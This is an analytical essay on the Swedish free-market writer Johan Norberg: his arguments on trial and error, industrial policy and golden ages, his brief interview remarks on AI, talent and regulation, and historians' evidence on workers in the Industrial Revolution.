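# Johan Norberg's interviews, podcasts and talks on artificial intelligence

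## Who Johan Norberg is and how he argues for free markets

Johan Norberg, born in Stockholm in 1973, is a Swedish author, lecturer and documentary filmmaker who defends free markets, free trade and open societies. He holds a master's degree in the history of ideas from Stockholm University, and since 2007 he has been a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2023 he has discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in a number of interviews, podcasts and talks, usually in passing and while promoting books on other subjects. His remarks draw on a general argument about how societies find out what works, which he had already developed for trade and economic policy.

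In high school Norberg was an anarchist who opposed industrial society, but he gave up this view when he found he could not sympathise with its ideal of pre-industrial life. *In Defense of Global Capitalism* (2001) was his answer to the anti-globalisation movement. *Progress* (2016) collects evidence of improvement in ten areas, including food, sanitation and literacy. *Open* (2020) argues for openness, by which he means a willingness to admit foreign goods, people and ideas and to tolerate dissent. *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023) is about economic institutions, and *Peak Human* (2025) is about golden ages, his term for periods when a society innovates in many fields at once and living standards rise. Norberg's *CV* also lists documentaries for American public television on Sweden, India, corporate subsidies and Adam Smith. It lists no technical work on AI, and he speaks about the subject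 as a historian and an advocate.

Many of his hosts already agree with him. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a Washington group that campaigns against regulation and had given him an award in 2019, held a forum on *The Capitalist Manifesto* that October. Norberg said there that he wrote the book because his side seemed to be losing the debate on economics. He partly blames what one may call pessimism bias, a tendency to think the state or prospects of the world are worse than the evidence shows. He often points out that since 2000, extreme poverty has fallen by about 130,000 people a day and child mortality by about half.

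He is less careful with figures for the pessimism itself. In a lecture in Warsaw in September 2025, printed in *Why will the free market save the world?* (Norberg and Balcerowicz, 2025), he said that 56 per cent of people worldwide, and 46 per cent of all Americans, think humanity is doomed. According to the footnote, his source is a survey of young people about climate anxiety, which does not measure the views of whole populations.

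### Experiment with one's own money

Norberg's economic argument starts from the knowledge that people have about their own work. At the Competitive Enterprise Institute, he used the example of a cup of coffee. Making one takes the work of tens of thousands of people, including growers, truckers, insurers, makers of the plastic bags that keep in the aroma, and chemists who produce the pheromones that stop moths from breeding in the warehouse. Many of them don't know they are helping to make coffee. Each knows things about a particular job that no central office could collect, and prices draw them to where their work is worth most. A "coffee czar" who tried to direct them all would lose that knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same case in the 1940s.

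If knowledge is so scattered, nobody can say in advance which new idea will succeed. Norberg therefore wants trial and error, in which many people try things at their own risk and drop what fails. His favourite example in Warsaw was a cooling vest. People who dress up as animals at fan conventions overheat in their costumes, and one of them devised a vest with cooling chemicals to wear underneath. The US military, whose soldiers also wear heavy gear in hot weather, began to buy it. Norberg said no planning committee would have looked for better military equipment at such a convention.

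The words "at their own risk" are important because a business that is losing its own money gets constant feedback from customers and lenders, and sooner or later it has to change or close. Capital and workers then move to something better. Norberg compares the market to a minefield with new products on the far side, and sees profit as the reward that persuades people to cross. That reward is small compared with the benefit to everyone else. He cites an estimate by William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations.

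Norberg's evidence that decentralised economies do better is broad but loose. He told both audiences that the companies with the most complex international supply chains recovered fastest in the pandemic because they were used to switching suppliers, but he named no study. In Warsaw he also said that income per person is seven times higher in the economically freest quarter of countries than in the least free quarter, and that people live 15 years longer. This correlation may partly reflect causation in the other direction, since rich countries can better afford the courts and administration on which economic freedom depends.

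### Why he distrusts industrial policy

Industrial policy is government support for chosen firms, sectors or technologies. In *My chat (+transcript) with Johan Norberg on the case for capitalism*, a conversation with Pethokoukis, Norberg granted that big technology companies fail all the time, just as industrial policies do. But he objected that when a government's favourite does badly, "you spend more money on these projects instead", and the lesson is lost. He applies the same reasoning to incumbents, the established firms, officials or thinkers who stand to lose from something new. He thinks low interest rates protected many old businesses that should have closed.

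He also warns against judging industrial policy only by its successes. By his count, 49 American states spent heavily to attract a biotechnology cluster. If one had succeeded, people would have credited the subsidy, but with so many states trying, one might have succeeded without it.

Norberg told Pethokoukis that European industrial policy had mostly given work to lobbyists and attorneys, who relabel what companies would have done anyway so that it qualifies for support. This complaint about subsidies is similar to, but distinct from, a complaint about regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain established firms end up serving them.

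Norberg's main example in Warsaw was Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that received subsidies from Sweden, Poland, Canada and Germany. It raised about $15 billion and had orders from European carmakers. Norberg said that to justify the support it received, the company planned factories in several countries and took on one fashionable project after another, including sodium-ion cells, wood-based batteries and a lithium refinery, while its first factory failed to produce ordinary car batteries on time. Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025.

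The case is weaker than it sounds, because Norberg did not say how much of the $15 billion was public. If private investors supplied a large part, people risking their own money also failed to stop in time. To support his theory, he would need to compare public and private backers of similar ventures, and a single bankruptcy involving both kinds of money does not provide that comparison.

He does think economists have made the comparison. Cafe Hayek (2025), an economics blog, quotes his claim in *The Capitalist Manifesto* that economists turned against industrial policy in the 1980s because its results disappointed them, not because they were neoliberals. In *Industrial Policy Is Back*, Sandström, Henrekson and Stenkula (2024) similarly call the current revival a gigantic mistake. They wrote for Mises Wire, a strongly free-market outlet, so their agreement adds little support to his view.

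### Quaero, the European search engine

Norberg gave Pethokoukis an older example, Quaero. He said the European, German and French governments heavily funded it as a "European Google", and that if that kind of coordination worked, people would now be looking things up on Quaero. News reports from the time support his account of the outcome, but the history is more complicated than his summary.

Jacques Chirac, then president of France, conceived the project in 2005 as a joint effort with Germany. O'Brien (2006) reported talks about investing €1 billion to €2 billion in it over five years, with governments and companies in both countries sharing the cost. The partnership soon broke up. Some of the German participants left in 2006 to pursue their own engine, Theseus, and the European Commission cleared €120 million in German aid for it the following year, according to Marketing Week's *French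 Government gives cash to Euro Google rival development* (2008).

The remaining project was a French-led research programme on the automatic processing of digital multimedia content, with 23 partners under the electronics group Thomson. The European Commission (2008) raised no objection to €99 million in French aid for it. The Mail & Guardian put the total budget at €199 million over five years, with a little under half coming from the French state. In March 2008, three years after Chirac's idea, Expatica (2008) reported that the project had not started because it lacked funding.

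In these reports, the Commission cleared national subsidies, and the aid to Quaero itself came from France. The larger problem for Norberg is that he says governments respond to failure by spending more, but Quaero's budget ended up at between a tenth and a fifth of the first plan. A quarrel among the partners also split the project in two. This is closer to trial and error than he allows. Quaero does show governments announcing a goal they could not reach, but private search engines also lost to Google, so it is weak evidence about who would have done better.

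Norberg did not address the Commission's economic argument for the subsidy. Expatica reported the Commission's view that Quaero would bring "positive externalities", meaning benefits to people who had not paid for it, and that the market would not support the project by itself. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create fits that reasoning, since private investors may pass over research that would be worth a great deal to everyone else. Norberg uses the estimate to defend profits, but an advocate of public research funding could use it just as easily. That advocate would then have to answer Norberg's other point, that officials are poor judges of which research to fund.

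### China's village enterprises

Norberg acknowledged to Pethokoukis that China is the example people most often raise against him. He answers that its thirty years of rapid growth came from sectors the government had not planned. Farmers secretly privatised their land and started village enterprises, and the Communist Party let them continue after noticing that they were doing better than its own schemes. The Party then permitted experiments such as processing goods for export. It hoped to keep these apart from the rest of the economy, but they worked so well that they spread. Meanwhile, the large state-owned companies wasted cheap credit.

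In *Capitalism Made Us All Richer. So Why Are We Unhappy?*, an interview with Gillespie for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Norberg said that China's present effort to pick winners dates from around the global financial crisis, and especially from Xi Jinping's time in power. It therefore cannot explain the country's earlier growth. Norberg thinks it may end that growth, because the subsidies go to the least productive companies and make them even less productive.

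The order of events matters because Americans who want to copy Chinese industrial policy may be copying something that came after the success. But Norberg gave no figures and named no study for the village story in either interview, and he mentioned "plenty of research" on subsidised companies without saying whose. Until someone checks his account against independent data, it is his reading of Chinese history. That check would need to establish how much of the growth came from village enterprises, and how many of those were private start-ups rather than companies owned by village governments.

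In Norberg's account, the Party played a part too, by watching what farmers were doing, comparing their results with its own and extending what worked. A government can apparently also learn by trial and error, at least when it lets other people run the experiments. That is compatible with Norberg's dislike of central plans, but it gives the state a larger role than his contrast between entrepreneurs and planners suggests.

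### Harm to third parties

The main objection to Norberg's case is that a trade can harm people who are not part of it. At the Competitive Enterprise Institute he praised the "double thank you", the way buyer and seller thank each other because both have gained. Their neighbours may have lost, however, and economists call this kind of harm to third parties a negative externality. Econlib's *Why I am Skeptical of Market Failure Corrections* describes the textbook remedy, a tax named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, and then questions it. The objection challenges a central assumption of the argument from trial and error, that people who experiment bear the losses when they are wrong. A factory that dumps its waste in a river passes part of the loss to people downstream, so it has no financial reason to stop.

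The Curious Worldview podcast episode *Johan Norberg* covers this problem for about twenty-one minutes. In the podcast's newsletter, *Johan Norberg Bronzed By The Blinding Spotlight Of Elon Musk*, the host added that when one country legislates against a harm, it may only push the harm into another. Norberg gives his own views on the subject in his printed interviews with *Reason* and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

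One of his replies is that growth pays for environmental protection. Richer countries score better on the Environmental Performance Index, which combines 40 indicators, and about 40 countries have cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew. This partly answers the objection, but he did not tell Gillespie whether the emissions figures include goods made abroad. If they don't, they can't show whether rich countries have reduced the harm or moved it elsewhere.

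Norberg also replies that the profit motive saves resources. A drinks can now contains about a fifth of the metal it did when he was young, because manufacturers save a lot of money by making the walls thinner. Soviet economists, he said, found that their factories used twice as much energy and material as American ones for the same output. Both examples involve things that manufacturers have to buy, but the objection is about pollution, such as smoke, that they can often release for free.

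Norberg also argues that producing less would be worse. When the world shut down in 2020, emissions fell by no more than 6 per cent and, by his estimate, 60 million people dropped into extreme poverty. This is a serious argument against shrinking the economy, but not against a pollution tax, which would leave companies free to grow in cleaner ways.

When Gillespie asked whether the demand for a cleaner environment limits what happens in the marketplace, Norberg conceded that it does. He said consumers and businesses sometimes bring about the improvement themselves, but "quite often it's also some sort of mandates or taxes". *The Capitalist Manifesto* likewise accepts that some rules are necessary for safety and the environment. But Norberg writes that every ban or requirement makes it a little harder and slower for the thousands of people behind a product to adapt. Kent Lassman, who hosted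 the forum at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, read that passage aloud and said it sounded like an account of why his organisation exists.

Norberg replied that the burden is heaviest on inventions, because officials could not have had them in mind when they wrote the rules. When asked what he would like younger scholars to study, he named the relationship between innovation and regulation and called for many more case studies.

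## What Norberg has said about AI in interviews

Norberg's clearest remarks on AI come from his conversation with James Pethokoukis, an American economics writer whose podcast, *Faster, Please!*, promotes quicker technological progress. The episode is undated but is probably from late 2023, because the introduction describes *The Capitalist Manifesto* as Norberg's latest book, and Norberg compares child deaths "last year" with those in 2002 to show what changed over twenty years. AI comes up twice in 25 minutes, for about seven sentences in total.

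### The question about Ahmari

Pethokoukis read out a tweet by Sohrab Ahmari, whom he described as a right-wing populist writer. Ahmari wrote that a new age of industrial war was beginning, that the "California ideology" and neoliberalism were finished, and that the state, companies and labour would now coordinate closely. He added that it had taken security threats to bring this about, and ended with "I'll take it." Pethokoukis asked Norberg why he wouldn't take it.

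Norberg called it a scary prospect. He said Silicon Valley had succeeded because nobody decided the outcomes in advance, and that Ahmari was wrong to think one solution would fix everything. Norberg often argues for trial and error, but here he extended the argument across borders, saying a country also needs people elsewhere to work on the same problems so that it can learn from them. He pointed to America's economy, which he said had been slightly smaller than Europe's fifteen years earlier and was now almost a third bigger.

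His next example was AI. "We thought that China would come up with it," he said, and he gave two reasons why America had done so well instead. The first was that Chinese developers must also train their models in "what not to say". The second was that America learns from foreigners. He said that more than half of its top AI experts have education or background in other countries, and that almost a third come from China. He concluded that if Americans want to win against China, they have to let lots of Chinese people "do the work for us".

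AI was therefore an example in an argument about industrial policy and immigration. Neither man discussed what the technology might do or how governments should treat it.

The talk of winning is unusual for Norberg. Moments earlier he had warned against "geopolitical divisions and nationalist temptations". That November he gave an interview to the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, published as *The Capitalist Manifesto with Johan Norberg* (2023). According to its description, he objects to treating the world economy as a zero-sum game in which countries fight to control innovations. When he talked of winning, he may have been addressing listeners who do want to beat China, and telling them that they too should favour immigration.

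### Foreign researchers in American AI

Norberg named no source for his talent figures and left out details needed to interpret them. "Education or background in other countries" could describe a researcher who grew up in Shanghai or an American who spent two years at Oxford. "Top" experts might mean people with the most cited papers or people with senior jobs at leading companies, and the two groups could have different origins.

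Even exact figures would show only that people from abroad do much of the work in American AI. To show that this is why America leads, Norberg would also need some idea of how well its companies and universities would have done without these people. It seems unlikely that they could have replaced half their best people without loss, so the argument is plausible, and it is the stronger of his two.

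He makes the same case about the past without mentioning AI. In The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Johan Norberg Transcript* (2025), he said that the Dutch Republic advertised in French-language newspapers to attract Huguenot refugees, and that its openness brought in engineers, bankers and skilled artisans as well as philosophers.

If almost a third of America's best AI researchers come from China, as his figures indicate, then China produces many top researchers but loses many of them, an implication he did not discuss. China could keep more of them without easing censorship if the United States admitted fewer or Chinese companies offered them better jobs.

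### Censorship and Chinese models

Norberg did not explain how censorship holds Chinese AI back. Developers may lose time training and testing a model to avoid forbidden political subjects. Fear of the authorities may also keep people from starting companies. He made a point similar to the second later in the conversation, when he told Pethokoukis that China's government had spent the past few years destroying technology, education and gaming businesses because authoritarians are bad at spotting potential. American companies also train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making weapons, but the forbidden subjects are different, and so are the people who choose them.

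By late 2026 the best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest American models. Some American companies still use them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba.

Censorship has not stopped Chinese developers from making models that American businesses want, though it may slow them down. If Norberg is right, one would expect Chinese models to lag by some months, but American limits on exports of advanced chips could also explain the lag, and he offered no way to tell the two causes apart. Censorship probably matters little to a company that wants help writing code. A company that does mind can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of the restrictions.

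Some American politicians want to keep Chinese models out of government work and build up American alternatives. This is close to what Ahmari described, where a security threat draws the state further into industry.

Speaking about the Song dynasty, which ruled from the tenth to the thirteenth century, Norberg told The Atlas Society that the Chinese become "remarkably innovative" when they have some freedom. If he believes the same of China today, he has to explain the success of its AI companies. They may have had more room to experiment than his remark about censorship suggests, as village enterprises did in his account of China's earlier growth, or innovation may need less political freedom than he thinks.

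Another of his general remarks fits the Chinese record better. In an interview for the website Human Progress, he told Chelsea Follett, a colleague at the Cato Institute, that he had a hard time imagining one part of the world speeding ahead of all the others. He said that people can now imitate ideas faster than in the past, if they are open to them. He was talking about future golden ages and did not mention AI. But if the same is true of AI, the American lead he described in 2023 should not last long.

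### Regulation and "the new weird stuff"

AI came up a second time near the end of the conversation, after Pethokoukis asked Norberg for a quick case for capitalism. He told Norberg to imagine sitting on a plane beside someone who had heard a lot about inequality, wage stagnation and losing to the Chinese. Norberg answered that capitalism is much better than people think but could be better still, and Pethokoukis asked him to say more about how it could be better.

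Norberg began his answer with the old businesses that low interest rates had protected. He said capital and labour were now starting to move to new fields, "with everything from mRNA technology to the new space race to AI". But he complained of "a mindset and a regulatory situation" in which people don't want to experiment with "the new weird stuff". He said new goods, services and jobs depend on such experiments, so society can't be too protective of its old, safe ways.

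Norberg named no law, agency or proposal that was holding AI back. He mentioned AI as a field where things were already moving, then complained about the general climate. The remark could be read as opposition to strict AI regulation, which would fit his other views, but he didn't say which rules he would drop or whether he would keep any. He accepts some safety rules elsewhere, so we can't infer his position on AI rules from his general dislike of regulation.

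The examples also fit his complaint poorly. AI has advanced very quickly since he made it. Earlier in the conversation, he had praised the speed of the pandemic vaccines, saying innovators came up with one in about three months. The American government was also a large early customer for mRNA vaccines and private rockets, so these fields did not grow simply because officials stayed out of the way.

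### Eighteen minutes on jobs

Norberg's longest discussion of AI is on the Curious Worldview podcast, where the chapter "Will AI Destroy The Labour Market?" lasts almost 18 minutes. The episode is probably from 2024, since another chapter is called "Anxious Generation" and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation* that year.

The host of Curious Worldview wrote in the show's newsletter that Norberg compares AI to earlier disruptive technologies, and that the market adapted each time. This is the host's wording, and it only outlines an argument. Markets can adapt while the people who lost their jobs never find equally good ones, and the summary doesn't include how long Norberg thinks the adjustment would take or whether he thinks anyone should help those workers. The argument is also about employment, so it doesn't show what he thinks about other dangers from AI.

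The host added that they got onto the subject "unintentionally". He had mainly wanted to ask about the harmful effects of globalisation and whether a global free market can solve them.

### Where AI is missing

Since 2025 most of Norberg's interviews have been about *Peak Human*, and the records of them rarely mention AI. It does not come up in the transcripts of his conversations with Follett or with Jennifer Grossman, who runs The Atlas Society, an organisation devoted to the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand. The description of the Institute of Economic Affairs' *How to Save Western Civilisation* (2025) lists excessive regulation among the threats to the West but does not mention AI.

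Several hosts outside the free-market movement have also interviewed him. Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked him about immigration and the retreat from globalisation, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *HIGHLIGHTS*. New Zealand's public broadcaster announced its interview as *If this is the Golden Age, how do we make the most of it?* (RNZ, 2025) and wrote it up in *Decline and fall*. The International Monetary Fund published *Johan Norberg on What Makes and Breaks Golden Eras* (2026). None of these accounts mentions AI, and neither does the description of Norberg and Fortier's *Peak Human* (2025), an episode of the libertarian podcast The Liberty Exchange. The Cato Institute's *Johan Norberg discusses his book, Peak Human* (2025) lists no topic except the book for his appearance on the *What Could Go Right?* podcast.

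| Date | Host or outlet | AI in the published record |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Kent Lassman, Competitive Enterprise Institute | Absent from transcript |
| November 2023 | Kristian Niemietz, Institute of Economic Affairs | Absent from short description |
| Probably late 2023 | Pethokoukis | Two brief remarks |
| Probably 2024 | Curious Worldview | Almost 18 minutes, on jobs |
| June 2025 | Tom Clougherty, Institute of Economic Affairs | Absent from description |
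| July 2025 | *What Could Go Right?*, listed by the Cato Institute | Listing names only the book |
| July 2025 | RNZ | Absent from written account |
| 2025 or later | Chelsea Follett, Human Progress | Absent from transcript |
| October 2025 | Nicolai Tangen, Norges Bank Investment Management | Absent from description |
| December 2025 | Jennifer Grossman, The Atlas Society | Absent from transcript |
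| December 2025 | Jonathan Fortier, The Liberty Exchange | Absent from description |
| February 2026 | International Monetary Fund | Absent from description |
| May 2026 | Nick Gillespie, Reason | Description mentions the "promise" of AI |

A transcript is much better evidence that Norberg did not discuss AI than a description, which can easily leave out a short exchange. Even in the transcripts, he is silent on AI partly because Lassman, Follett and Grossman did not ask him about it. All three broadly share his outlook. Grossman, for example, suggested that Western leaders who envied China's power during the pandemic resembled the Athenian aristocrats who admired Sparta, and Norberg told her it was "a great point".

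Pethokoukis pressed Norberg harder by reading out Ahmari's opposing view and then asking where close coordination between state, business and labour had worked well. Pethokoukis doesn't seem to share Ahmari's view, since he remarked that Japan had once looked like the model to copy and that China no longer seemed able to make planning work either. The host of Curious Worldview challenged Norberg more directly on AI by asking whether it would destroy the labour market. Norberg's two remarks about AI to Pethokoukis were not answers to questions about AI, and Pethokoukis did not follow up on them.

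This makes the remarks limited evidence of a settled view. In conversation Norberg uses examples that support his point, and some of them are simplified, as his account of Quaero was. His answer to Ahmari shows that he thought AI a good example of what openness can achieve, but not how he would weigh that benefit against a serious risk, which nobody had asked him to do.

### From 2018 to 2026

Norberg's most direct statement about AI risk is *Dead Wrong* (2018), a video about killer robots that predates all of these interviews. The accompanying text describes Elon Musk's warnings that AI is "more dangerous than nukes" and that super robots will see humans as rivals, kill them in self-defence and take over the world. Its verdict on Musk is "He's Dead Wrong." Musk later recommended Norberg's book *The Capitalist Manifesto* to his followers.

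The verdict may be weaker than it sounds, because it is the catchphrase of Free To Choose Media's series *Dead Wrong® with Johan Norberg*. The series uses the same words in response to claims about debt relief, market concentration and Swedish taxes. The entry on outsourcing government services uses them too, but also calls outsourcing "certainly not ideal". The video shows that Norberg publicly rejected a dramatic version of the case for AI danger in 2018, but it is weak evidence about his view of the much more capable systems that came later.

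Between 2023 and 2025 his emphasis changed little. In The Atlas Society's interview, viewer Lisa Moran asked whether today's civilisations were in danger of decline or on the verge of a golden age. Norberg answered that he saw many danger signs, including growing regulation, unsustainable debts, limits on trade, and Russian and Chinese pressure on their neighbours, but that creativity in the economy and technology gave him hope. He said his mood depended on whether he was reading news about politics or about technology and science.

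He had expressed the same hope and worry in his conversation with Pethokoukis, where he described new technology moving ahead and a cautious mindset standing in its way. He listed more political dangers in 2025, but Moran had asked about the fate of civilisations, which invites a longer list. Norberg also told RNZ that the turn towards self-protection had been under way for 10 to 15 years, so he did not see it as new. He didn't name AI in his answer to Moran. He may naturally have had it in mind in late 2025, but he could equally have meant medicine or energy.

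AI may be getting more of his attention. Reason wrote in its description of its 20 May 2026 interview, *Why Populism Leads to Decline*, that Norberg "explores the promise of artificial intelligence" after explaining why he thinks optimism and innovation can still win. "Promise" is the magazine's word. AI does not appear in the chapter headings, which run from the Roman Republic to tariffs and China.

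## Norberg's historical case against fear of new technology, and its critics

*Peak Human* is about seven golden ages: Athens, Rome, Abbasid Baghdad, Song China, Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic and the English-speaking world. Norberg wanted to know how they arose and why most ended, and he thinks fear was a major reason for their decline. In his interviews with Chelsea Follett and Jennifer Grossman, he made this argument about innovation in general, not about AI. Applying it to AI is an extrapolation that works better for some dangers than for others.

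### How fear ends a golden age

Norberg says decline often starts when a shock, such as a war, makes people anxious. He told Human Progress that this leads to "some sort of societal fight or flight instinct". People want to hide from the world behind walls and give power to a strong man who promises to protect them. The new rulers impose a single solution on everyone, so fewer people can try out their own ideas. Growth then stops, he says, because a society has to keep producing new knowledge and wealth.

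Norberg's most vivid example is the Dutch Republic in 1672, when England and France invaded at the same time. Panicked citizens wanted William of Orange to take total power, and the republic began purging its universities of independent thinkers. Rioters lynched Johan de Witt, who had led the country during its golden age, and ate parts of his body.

Controls can also outlast the people who introduced them. Norberg told The Atlas Society that in the 830s the Abbasid caliphs set up an inquisition to impose the doctrines of the Mu'tazila, a school of theology that valued reason. Later caliphs used the same methods against the Mu'tazila. The Abbasids also built state religious schools, which paid scholars to repeat one approved version of Sunni Islam. Norberg told Follett that scientific and technical writing declined in each area when it got these schools. This is one of his better pieces of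 evidence because it links the decline to particular places and dates, but he did not name the research behind it.

He also told Grossman that innovation is always controversial because political, intellectual and economic incumbents "don't really like it". He thinks regulations and limits on trade build up because people want stability.

Pessimism bias explains only part of this. The danger to the Dutch in 1672 was real, and Norberg calls it an existential moment, but he thinks they reacted badly. He advises people to "count to 10" when afraid, which is equally useful whether the danger is real or exaggerated.

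Norberg's remark about incumbents is closer to a claim about regulatory capture, but he did not tell either interviewer that established firms bend rules in their favour. In his examples, rulers and churches impose controls to restore order or strengthen their authority. Showing that large AI companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals would require other evidence.

### Song China and the Ming reversal

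Norberg thinks Song China came close to an industrial revolution. Its farmers had property rights, borrowed crops from abroad and learned new ways to irrigate, and the population doubled. City authorities had confined people to separate districts after dark and used drums to tell them when they could go to market. Traders and other residents began to break down the district walls, and when the authorities saw that this brought prosperity, they allowed more freedom. China made more iron and steel than Europe could for several hundred years afterwards, and experimented with water-powered textile machines. According to Norberg, some economic historians think it almost industrialised about 400 years before Britain.

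After the Mongol invasion and civil strife, the Ming dynasty took power in the fourteenth century and promised to restore stability. In Norberg's telling, it destroyed machinery, let China's great fleet rot in harbour, burned the maps, introduced the death penalty for foreign trade and made people dress as they had 400 years earlier. This brought stability, followed by centuries of stagnation.

Norberg's account omits that the early Ming court built ships on a large scale and, between 1405 and 1433, sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, some of which reached East Africa. The court gave up such expeditions only afterwards, and in 1567 it relaxed the ban on private sea trade. The voyages partly support Norberg, since a court that could launch them by decree could also end them that way. But they don't fit his picture of a dynasty that closed itself off from the start.

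The Mongol conquest is another possible cause of the decline. Norberg told Grossman that the war lasted almost half a century, but he argues that China could have recovered because much of the technology and many of the trade routes survived. He may be right, but nobody can observe what China would have done under different rulers, or whether its textile machines would have led to factories.

He also gave two accounts of how the boom began, which can both be true but give the state different roles. He told Follett that it did not come from a plan at the emperor's court, and that officials mostly allowed what people were already doing. He told Grossman that the Song government needed tax revenue to pay its soldiers, so it took a more active part and "actively encouraged mobility, commerce, urbanization" through property rights.

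### The flying shuttle

Norberg's favourite example of how rare invention is is the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send thread across the loom by pulling a cord. John Kay patented it in England in 1733. Norberg told Grossman that it required no special knowledge or materials, and that any weaver could have found it by trial and error, but nobody did for 5,000 years. He concludes that invention depends on a culture that is excited about discovery.

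Norberg says nobody had thought of the idea earlier, and he admits that this still puzzles historians. He does not say that weavers had thought of it and that frightened rulers or jealous guilds suppressed it, so the example supports a different claim from the one about fear.

High wages may be part of the answer. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, notes that real wages in eighteenth-century Britain and the Low Countries were higher than anywhere else in Eurasia. A labour-saving device was worth more there. But high wages can't be the whole explanation either, because the Dutch had them too and did not invent the shuttle.

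### Choosing seven successes

Norberg told Follett that he consulted "the smartest people I know" and the best historians, drew up a long list of places that had made tremendous progress, and kept the most impressive ones. This is a sensible way to choose chapters for a book, but it limits what the book can show about causes. If all seven societies were open, openness may have made them flourish, but testing that would also require counting the open societies that stayed poor and the frightened ones that closed for a while and then recovered.

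Norberg does make some comparisons, which are better evidence than a list of successful societies. He contrasts the Dutch Republic, which tolerated several faiths and prospered, with neighbours that fought over religion, and Athens, which left behind philosophy and architecture, with Sparta, which left almost nothing. He also compares each society with its own past.

The turning point in most of Norberg's stories coincides with a war, which complicates his argument. Athens fought Sparta, the Mongols invaded China, religious conflict spread through Renaissance Europe, and two powers attacked the Dutch. War can make people both poorer and less tolerant, so intolerance may accompany a decline without causing much of it. Baghdad is a better case for him, because he dates its decline to at least 200 years before the Mongols arrived in the 1250s.

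His strong men don't always do harm, either. The frightened Dutch turned to William of Orange in 1672, and he invaded England in 1688. Norberg credits that invasion with bringing Dutch ideas about property rights, free speech and limits on royal power to Britain. He also told Grossman that Augustus, Rome's first emperor, replaced ruthless tax collection with predictable taxes and set off "an explosion of creativity and of business". Concentrated power may still be harmful on average, but we can't judge how harmful from seven success stories.

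### Workers in the Industrial Revolution

Norberg believes people misremember the Industrial Revolution. He told Grossman that it ended poverty and child labour rather than creating them. He relies on the historian Emma Griffin, who drew on hundreds of working people's autobiographies in *Liberty's Dawn* (Griffin, 2014) and found that industrialisation raised incomes and improved literacy. Norberg said these workers remembered being able to feed their children and buy more clothes, and some were astonished that children had begun to fuss over their food. He cites Griffin's conclusion that only poets and other literary writers complained consistently.

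The autobiographies record what workers thought, which wage tables cannot do, but the people who wrote them were unusual. Jane Humphries, in *Through the Mill*, accepts that the writers came from typical families but points out that they later did better than most. Griffin's sample has about 350 writers, and only 12 of those born in the countryside remained farm workers. One writer in the sample called his memoir *From Workhouse to Lord Mayor*. Pat Hudson (2013), reviewing *Liberty's Dawn*, adds that very few of the writers were women, and that data on wages, disease and poor relief give a darker picture of the average worker's life.

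Some of the memoirs are dark too. Benjamin Shaw, a skilled textile worker, lived in poverty for years, lost a leg to disease and buried his wife and four of his children. He blamed factory noise for the deafness of two of his daughters. Humphries also finds a boom in child labour in the autobiographies, with children starting work younger, and Griffin accepts both findings. Norberg is right that rich industrial countries eventually ended most child labour, but early industrialisation increased it.

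#### Average wages

Allen calls the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

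He argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, so the profit rate doubled. Owners invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital for the new methods, wages began to grow with output. This partly supports Norberg, because the profits paid for the growth that later benefited workers. But many people who lived through the early decades died before they could benefit.

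Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this. Using newer data, he finds that output per worker rose by about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by about 12 per cent, a much smaller gap. He also corrects Allen's calculation of labour's share of national income. That share equals the real wage divided by output per worker, but both must be adjusted using the same prices. Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought. Crafts uses the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton goods, whose prices were falling fast, and finds that labour's share hardly changed.

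Crafts therefore thinks the period is a poor model for current fears that AI will shift income away from workers. He thinks productivity simply grew slowly. He adds that the population grew so fast that, in earlier times, wages would have been expected to fall by about a quarter. This is good support for Norberg's view that industrialisation helped, though even by Crafts's figures the average worker's living standard rose by only about 0.2 per cent a year for half a century.

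#### The handloom weavers

An average can also hide one group's heavy losses. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024) studied cotton handloom weavers, who mostly worked at home. Spinning machines at first made them better off, because cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weaving. Then factories adopted the power loom. Handloom weavers' average pay fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its buying power more than halved. There were about 240,000 handloom weavers by then, while factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving.

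Employers hire based on what one more worker would add. A machine can raise output per worker and still reduce what an extra worker adds, so higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers benefit when technology also creates new tasks for them and they have enough political and bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Handloom weavers had little of either kind of power, because fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832 and the law did not let workers bargain collectively.

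Workers' fears seem to have matched what was happening to their jobs quite closely. Some rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but such protests stopped once the growing trade absorbed the people who had lost work. Anger about power looms lasted because the weavers found no such new work. They correctly understood what was happening to them, which is awkward for Norberg, whose stories treat fear mainly as something that makes people act against their own interests.

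Griffin's writers and the weavers can both be right, since industrialisation gave ambitious people new chances and also destroyed a trade. Acemoglu and Johnson cite later work in which Griffin stresses that hunger was common in both farming and industrial districts, and that men's rising wages did not always make families better off.

Acemoglu and Johnson warn that AI could do to many workers what the power loom did to weavers, and could let managers monitor the remaining workers more closely. Knowable Magazine reports that they favour government intervention and retraining so that the benefits reach more people, but they do not want to stop the technology. Norberg would probably object that officials can't know in advance which uses of AI will create good jobs. This is a fair objection to governments choosing technologies, but a weak one to helping people whose trade has disappeared. He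 could also point out that laws against collective bargaining restricted freedom too.

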